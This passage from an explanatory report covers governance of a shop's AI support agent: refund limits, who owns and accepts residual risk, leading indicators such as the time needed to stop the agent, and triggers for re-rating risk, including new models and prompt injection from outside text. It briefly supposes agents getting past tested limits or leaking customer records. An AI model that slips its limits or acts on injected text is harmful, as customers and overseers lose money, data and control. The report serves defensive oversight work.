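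OpenAI and the agencies still disagree about whether a company can rely on a low residual rating for a task with a high inherent risk. Records from many companies would help settle this if they included the number of tasks agents completed, the number of times a tested limit failed, and the resulting losses. OpenAI's position would be stronger if losses stayed within the limits, including during attacks and after model updates. The agencies' position would be stronger if agents often got past limits that had passed their tests, or caused kinds of harm that the limits didn't cover.

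Until such records exist, a sensible dividing line is whether a mistake can be reversed. If a $10,000 refund limit turns out to be too high, the shop can afford the loss and lower the limit the next day, but it can't take back 200,000 customers' addresses once they have leaked. It is therefore reasonable to let the agent issue small refunds, but not to give it access to every customer's record.

### Who owns the entry and accepts the remaining risk

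Under the filing rule described earlier, the payments manager, who can set the refund limit, should own the refund entry, and the customer database manager should own the leak entry. The person who built the agent can advise both but shouldn't decide alone that the controls are good enough.

Owning a risk and accepting it can be separate jobs. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a US federal agency where a system owner is responsible for a system's risks but an authorising official is accountable for them. At the shop, the finance director could accept the remaining refund risk because they answer for the loss. When a risk is significant for the whole enterprise, risk officers can propose a response, but senior management makes the final decision.

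The acceptance should state the amount, the controls it depends on and an expiry date. For the refund entry, it might read: "The finance director accepts an expected loss of $3,650 a year until 1 June, provided the $10,000 limit remains in force and passes a monthly test." It should also mention the wider $20,000 estimate, so the director doesn't treat $3,650 as a precise forecast.

### What to watch, and when to rate the risk again

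Quinn and colleagues distinguish between audits, which look back at what happened, and leading indicators, which can warn of trouble before a loss. For the support agent, the shop could watch:

- refunds that the payment provider refuses because of the limit;
- requests for records outside the current case;
- the share of harmless test requests that reviewers catch;
- the time needed to stop the agent in the latest drill;
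- standing permissions that let the agent act without approval.

The last of these can grow quickly. In June 2026, 49.5% of the active command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent had created a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. The owner should set a threshold for each indicator in advance. A week with no refused requests may be good news, but it could also mean that the logging has stopped working.

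Some changes should trigger a new rating immediately, even if every indicator looks normal.

| Change | What to estimate again | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Chance of success, maximum harm and new combinations | The agent gains access to the delivery system |
| A wider permission | Maximum harm | The daily refund limit rises to $50,000 |
| A new model | Chance of an attempt; any control that relies on a model | The supplier replaces the model overnight |
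| A new source of outside text | Number and success of prompt injection attempts | The agent starts reading product reviews |

The company should keep a new capability switched off until the owner has reviewed it. If the company can't delay a supplier's change, it can reduce the agent's access while it repeats the tests.

A change to the approval setting should also trigger a review. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, unless the customer had fixed a different setting. A register entry that listed "a person approves each action" could have become wrong that day, even though nobody at the customer's company had changed the agent.
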